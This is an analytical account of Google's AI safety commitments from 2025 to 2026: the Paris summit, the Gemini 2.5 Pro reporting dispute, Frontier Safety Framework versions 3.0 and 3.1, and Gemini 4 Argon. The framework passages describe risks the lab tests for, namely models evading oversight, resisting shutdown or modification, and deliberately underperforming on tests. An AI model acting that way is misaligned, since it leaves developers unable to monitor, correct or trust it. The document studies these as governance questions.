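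The critics objected mainly to how much discretion the new wording left Google. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the American privacy group EPIC, recalled that Google had adopted the original principles after an outcry over Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, and called their replacement vague. *Letter to Google on AI principles revisions* (2025), which Senator Markey's office sent to Sundar Pichai on 19 February, said the change raised "more questions than answers". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* doubted that current models were reliable enough to respect the laws of war, which require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came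 weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration, though the timing alone doesn't show why Google made it.

The practical consequences took longer to appear. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, covers the resignation of Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner. Turner said he had tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for nearly anything, including autonomous weapons.

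### Pichai's speech of 10 February

The French hosts focused the summit on adoption and investment, and Pichai's speech matched that focus. In *The AI Action Summit*, Pichai (2025) predicted that AI would be the most profound shift of our lifetimes. Most of the speech consists of examples, including protein research, flood forecasts, driverless taxis and a new partnership with the Institut Curie in Paris on cancers that affect women.

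His main economic evidence was that the price developers paid to process a million tokens, the small chunks of text or other data that a model handles, had fallen 97% in 18 months, from four dollars to 13 cents. Google expected about $75 billion of capital spending in 2025, a quarter of the $300 billion that he said the major technology companies had committed for the year.

Pichai set four conditions for people to benefit from AI. Countries needed an ecosystem of companies that invent with AI and others that adopt it. They needed infrastructure, and they had to prepare workers, since one estimate he cited put 7% of European jobs at risk of automation. Finally, developers had to act boldly on the most transformative uses, and responsibly. He then gave four tests of good public policy:

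- It addresses risks without holding back innovation.
- It relies on existing law and fills the gaps, instead of creating entirely new laws wholesale.
- It is consistent from country to country.
- It promotes investment in infrastructure, people and adoption, including by governments themselves.

The test about existing law was pointed in the European Union, which had adopted a comprehensive AI law, the AI Act, the year before. The test about consistency repeats what Lue had asked for just before the Seoul summit.

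Pichai named the risks in two sentences under his fourth condition: factual errors, misuse such as deepfakes, and the effects on work, energy demand and the digital divide. None of these is among the severe risks in the framework that Google had updated six days earlier, and the prepared text mentions neither the framework nor the Seoul commitments. Near the end he said, "The biggest risk could be missing out." He argued that every generation fears what a new technology will do to its children and is almost always wrong, and gave as an example his own unease at watching his children learn mathematics on smartphones.

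### Hassabis in Paris

Hassabis was in the audience, and Pichai asked for a round of applause for his Nobel Prize. Hassabis's remarks that week were gloomier. In an interview with Axios, he said that the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep it safe. He thought rules had to be international, or nations would compete, and he saw little sign of the cooperation needed. In 2023 he had urged people to treat AI's risks as seriously as climate change. Now he cited climate policy as an example of countries failing to work together, which he said "doesn't bode well".

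He called Google a "huge proponent" of open science and open-source software, and said that openness speeds up progress. But openness also made it harder to stop people from using a general-purpose technology for harm. He offered no solution to this problem and expected it to get worse as companies built more powerful agents. He thought that even if developers solved the safety problems, economists, philosophers and social scientists should spend more time on what the world ought to look like after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a broad range of tasks better than humans. He was surprised by how little discussion there was, given how close he thought AGI was. Finance Magnates quoted him on 9 February as saying it was "perhaps 5 years" away.

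He went further on 12 February in a joint talk with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which A Letter a Day transcribed. He repeated his hope for a "CERN for AGI", in which countries would take the last few research steps together, and said the world also needed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor projects. He placed himself between the American and European approaches to regulation.

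### How far the two men disagreed

Like Pichai, Hassabis wanted countries to embrace AI. He thought it might help make most diseases curable within a decade. Both men wanted international rules. Pichai worried that AI could not flourish under fragmented regulation, while Hassabis worried that countries without common rules would race each other.

Some of the remaining contrast comes from the setting. Pichai, invited by the French president, was giving a prepared speech to heads of state who had come to talk about investment, while Hassabis was answering journalists' questions about danger. According to CSIS, the other companies that had signed in Seoul also used the Paris stage to promote innovation and new products, so Pichai's silence about the commitments was ordinary. When asked about competition, Hassabis sounded much like other technology executives. In *Google AI chief says DeepSeek's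 cost claims are 'exaggerated'* (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025), he said that the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the cost of its final training round, and that Google's Gemini was more efficient.

But the setting does not explain all of it. Pichai chose to rank the risks, and he could have mentioned the new framework without spoiling the mood. He and Hassabis also seem to have disagreed about whether earlier technologies are a good guide to AI. Pichai's reassurance depends on the idea that they are. Hassabis said in the talk with Amodei that many people, "even at the summit", still saw AI as just another technology, and that he thought it "different in category". He didn't name anyone, and Pichai did call AI a bigger shift than the personal computer. Still, if Hassabis is right, the needless worries of past generations give little reason to be reassured about AI.

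Hassabis was not simply a restraining influence on Google, either. In their post, he and Manyika cited global competition as a reason to loosen the company's rules, and a week later he warned that competition makes AI harder to keep safe. Someone who thinks a race is already under way and that it matters who wins can hold both views, but they support opposite choices when a company has to decide what to give up.

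Little is recorded about other Google executives in Paris. The framework's acknowledgements list Hassabis and Lue among those who led the work on version 2.0, and Lila Ibrahim, Manyika and Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, among its contributors. No public remarks by Ibrahim at the summit have surfaced, and Lue's interview with Semafor came out the week before. Pichai was still there on the second day, when the Associated Press photographed him listening to the American vice-president (News4JAX, *JD Vance is delivering a keynote speech at Paris AI summit*, 2025).

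### The declaration

The summit ended on 11 February with a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) listed 58 states as signatories, including China, France and India, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. Neither the United States, home to Google, nor the United Kingdom, home to Google DeepMind, signed.

Britain and the United States had roughly opposite reasons for refusing to sign the declaration. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American government declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, but CSIS reported that it disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to diversity and the environment. JD Vance, the vice-president, had told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative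 industry", as quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

Signing would have changed little for Google, because the declaration only "note[s]" the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul and sets no new deadline for companies. In Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, Yoshua Bengio said the summit had missed an opportunity to take major risks seriously.

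Hassabis had wanted oversight from many governments, but in July 2026 he proposed an American watchdog that would screen the most advanced models and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the industry would fund the watchdog, which would answer to the US government.

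## Whether Google has kept the Seoul commitments, 2025 to 2026

Six weeks after the Paris summit, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without publishing safety results. Critics said this broke the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments that Google and 15 other companies had made in Seoul in May 2024, but Google said it was keeping them.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

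Google released the model publicly on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. A spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Fortune also asked whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model. Google, which had given earlier Gemini models to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), did not answer.

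On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, called the release "experimental", a limited rollout to collect feedback. She said Google would publish a model card when it launched the production version. But TIME later pointed out that Google had already rolled the model out to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

The model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It had only a brief section on safety and did not mention outside testing. On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document with detailed results. Google reported significant improvements in areas including hacking but did not consider any of them dangerous yet. The AI Agent Index, an online database of AI agents, records Google's conclusion that the model had not reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The April update mentioned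 "third-party external testers" without naming them. Google published further technical reports by June, but according to PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, none of them named the testers or stated whether governments had taken part.

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, took the matter to Parliament. In early July, the British technology secretary received a written question about whether Google had complied with the Seoul commitments. Feryal Clark, a minister in the department, replied on 7 July that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that AISI was in regular discussions with the major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). She also welcomed Google's recent framework, evidently version 2.0, and its plans to publish safety cases. She did not say whether Google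 had complied.

On 29 August, PauseAI released an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promises. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, lists their demands. They wanted Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name every outside tester along with the dates of the tests. (Both Nolan and TIME date the Seoul summit to February 2024. It took place in May.)

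Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including the Seoul ones, and that AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. It told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said it had shared the model with AISI only after the release on 25 March. This was the first clear public answer to a question reporters had been asking since April.

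### What the commitments required

Companies agree in paragraph I of the commitments to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google says it did so, and nobody has produced evidence that it didn't. Under the same paragraph, companies "should also consider" the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", so each company can decide whether and when a particular model needs outside testing. The paragraph does not require them to publish anything. PauseAI accuses Google only of violating the "spirit" of paragraph I, and the wording supports little more than that.

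In paragraph VII, which covers publication, companies promise "public transparency" about how they carry out the other commitments. The paragraph sets no deadline and does not require a report on each model. Nolan and Kahn point to another Seoul pledge, to disclose models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. That pledge more closely describes a model card, but it has no deadline either. Google could therefore argue that it reported late without breaking the commitments. This argument is technically sound, but a safety report is much less useful once hundreds of millions of people already have the model.

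The critics had a stronger case under an earlier promise, made at the White House in July 2023. Google had agreed to publish reports, including the results of dangerous-capability tests, for all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. Nolan and Kahn thought Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified. Calling the model experimental would not obviously exempt it, because the 2023 promise covered public releases.

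The charge against Google is strongest under paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, which requires companies to explain "how, if at all" outsiders, including governments, help to assess the risks of their models. A company could comply by announcing that it had used no outside testers, but it could not easily comply while refusing to say. From April to August, Google disclosed only that unnamed third parties had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it did not answer direct questions about governments. Paragraph VIII has no deadline, so the statement to TIME may have remedied the breach, but on an ordinary reading Google was not complying for those five months.

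The late delivery of the model to AISI did not breach the Seoul commitments, though it was at odds with the plan for testing before release that Google had endorsed at Bletchley. Paragraph VII asks companies to share sensitive details with trusted actors such as their home governments. Google's home government is that of the United States, even though Google DeepMind is based in London, so the commitments gave Britain no special claim to see the model. The more relevant question was whether Google had given anything to the American government, and its answer to TIME mentioned only the British institute.

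Other companies behaved similarly. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first card. When the parliamentarians wrote their letter, xAI had published nothing on Grok 4, which it had released in July. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that the group had singled out Google because it was nearby. He concluded that voluntary commitments "are just not working". The letter's demands support a narrower conclusion, because they include a definition of deployment, a timetable and a list of testers, none of which is in the Seoul text. The parliamentarians were asking Google to make a better promise as well as keep the one it had made.

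### Version 3.0 of the framework

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced three main changes, none of which was a timetable for safety reports.

The lab added a Critical Capability Level (CCL) for harmful manipulation. A model would reach this level if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, probably causing severe harm. The addition filled a gap that a reviewer of version 1.0 had criticised.

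Version 3.0 also dealt more fully with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It now considered cases in which a model might interfere with its operators' ability to direct, modify or shut it down, which Version 2.0 had approached through levels of "instrumental reasoning". Flynn and colleagues added protocols for models that can speed up AI research, because developers are likely to use such models in their own work, where a misaligned one could do damage.

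This led to the third change. The lab already required a safety case before it launched a model that had reached a CCL, and it now also required one for large internal deployments of models at the advanced research levels. A model that writes much of its successor's code can cause trouble even if it is never released, and a rule that applies only at launch would not cover it.

### Version 3.1 of the framework

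On 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind published version 3.1, which introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs). These are lower thresholds meant to catch "significant" risks before they become "severe". A model that reaches one gets a risk assessment and proportionate safeguards, but does not need a safety case.

| Level in version 3.1 | What a model at this level could do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
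| CBRN uplift TCL | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | None specified |
| CBRN uplift CCL | Help the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyber uplift CCL | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation CCL (exploratory) | Change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
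| Stealth and situational awareness TCL | Understand its surroundings and evade basic oversight well enough that developers cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | None specified |
| Machine learning R&D acceleration CCL | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and it has already done so | Level 3 |
| Machine learning R&D automation CCL | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

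The other main change replaced RAND level 2, which version 2.0 had recommended for the misuse CCLs, with "Security Level 2+". The new standard adds measures such as background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and a 24-hour response team to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomed both changes. It said other companies should consider something like the TCLs, but complained that Google DeepMind had not explained where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. That distinction is the only real difference between the two CBRN levels.

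The stealth TCL should be judged less favorably, because its definition is very close to that of the first instrumental reasoning level in version 2.0, which was a CCL. Google DeepMind has therefore moved an existing threshold into a lower category, and version 3.1 has no equivalent of the second instrumental reasoning level. The response is also weaker than in version 2.0, which recommended automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning at this point. Under version 3.1, the lab carries out periodic risk assessments and adds such monitoring to risky internal uses only if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable.

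Google has also removed the numbers from some thresholds. Version 2.0 illustrated its cyber uplift level with a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack, and its first research level with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress. Version 3.1 instead uses "severe scale" and "substantially accelerating". There may be good reasons for the change, since neither quantity is easy to measure. But under paragraph II of the Seoul commitments, companies should set thresholds and monitor how close their models are to them, and outsiders will find thresholds without numbers harder to check.

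Version 3.1 is clearer than its predecessor about when tests take place. The lab assesses a new frontier model against the CCLs before its first external deployment, and assesses later versions again if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. Version 2.0 required safety cases only before "general availability". Under the new rule, calling a release experimental would not by itself postpone the assessment. Low-risk deployments, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, are exempt if an internal body accepts the risk.

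The rules on stopping are firmer than version 2.0's in one respect but still fall short of the Seoul promise. A model that has reached a misuse CCL can go to outside users only after an internal body has found the remaining risk acceptable, whereas version 2.0 said only that a response plan "may involve" a hold. But Google DeepMind does not require these deployment safeguards for further development, which depends only on adequate security. In Seoul, Google promised not to "develop or deploy" a model if it could not keep the risks below the threshold.

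Whether a risk counts as acceptable also depends partly on competitors. If another company already offers a similar model with weaker safeguards, the lab may decide that its own release adds little risk. This is reasonable as a point about cause and effect, but it is weak as a safety standard because each company can cite the least careful of the others. Paragraph IV of the commitments makes no allowance for competitors' models and compares the remaining risk only with the company's own threshold.

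The GovAI post was most critical of the sections on accountability. Google DeepMind says it may involve outside experts "as needed", but doesn't say when, in what role or with what information. Its new governance section is one paragraph long and doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Version 2.0 had at least named the councils that would approve a response plan. The rule on warning governments has hardly changed since version 2.0.

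By this time the Seoul commitments were no longer the only reason to have a framework. According to the GovAI post, Anthropic and OpenAI had written separate documents to comply with California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the European Union's AI Act, while Google appeared to be using its one framework for both purposes. Because some good behaviour after 2025 is now legally required, it is weaker evidence that voluntary promises work.

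### South Korea and the change of leadership

Hassabis and Pichai both spoke at the next summit in the series, in New Delhi in February 2026. Two months later, Google DeepMind reached an agreement with South Korea's AI safety institute. This went beyond the Seoul commitments because South Korea, like Britain, is not Google's home government.

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the lab, so he will be in charge when the framework next faces a large test.

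### Gemini 4 Argon

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's new frontier model on 30 September. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google would withhold it from the public for the time being. The first users were a select group of cyber defenders in the Fairwind Program. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported that they got access without the usual guardrails. This was presumably meant to give defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers could use a similarly capable model. Google made the model generally available on 13 October, as Kavukcuoglu announced in a second post, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

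Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated only October 2026, so it came out after the announcement of the limited release. A shorter post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), appeared on the day of general release. If the full report came out the same day, as seems likely, the public received the model and the safety evidence together. In 2025, the gap was 22 days for the first card and 34 for the detailed results.

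The cyber defenders did get the model first. Version 3.1 lets Google skip a full assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers, but a frontier model without guardrails does not obviously qualify, even if the testers are careful. The Seoul commitments would require Google to assess the risks before such a release, but not to publish the assessment.

At more than 90 pages, the report is also far more detailed than the eight-page card of April 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* had already moved in this direction by describing separately how the company applied the framework to an earlier model. Google assessed Argon against the CCLs for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and against both critical and tracked levels for loss of control. In the CBRN assessment, it also considered whether the model might recognise a test and deliberately underperform,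 which would make a reassuring score unreliable.

To prevent misuse, Google trained the model for safety, added protections that operate while the model is in use, monitored accounts after launch so that it could act against abusers, and reserved some access for vetted users. It then tested whether these safeguards covered the dangerous requests they were meant to cover, and how well they withstood jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. These tests dealt with cyber and CBRN misuse. The report's chapter on safeguards has no corresponding section for manipulation, which the lab still calls an exploratory domain.

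Google barely mentioned outside testing in April 2025. The overview now has a section on it, as does each of the three misuse assessments. Paragraph VIII calls for this kind of account, and on this point the parliamentarians' complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro would be much harder to make about Argon.

Google's own judgement matters most in the assessment of AI research. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, but it did find that AI was automating some parts of the work, with humans still involved.

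The two findings are compatible, because speeding up some steps need not speed up the whole process if other steps still depend on people. But a model reaches the acceleration CCL once it "has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, and version 3.1 lets Google judge this partly from information about its own progress. The old benchmark of a doubled rate is gone, so outsiders have no agreed figure for checking Google's judgment.
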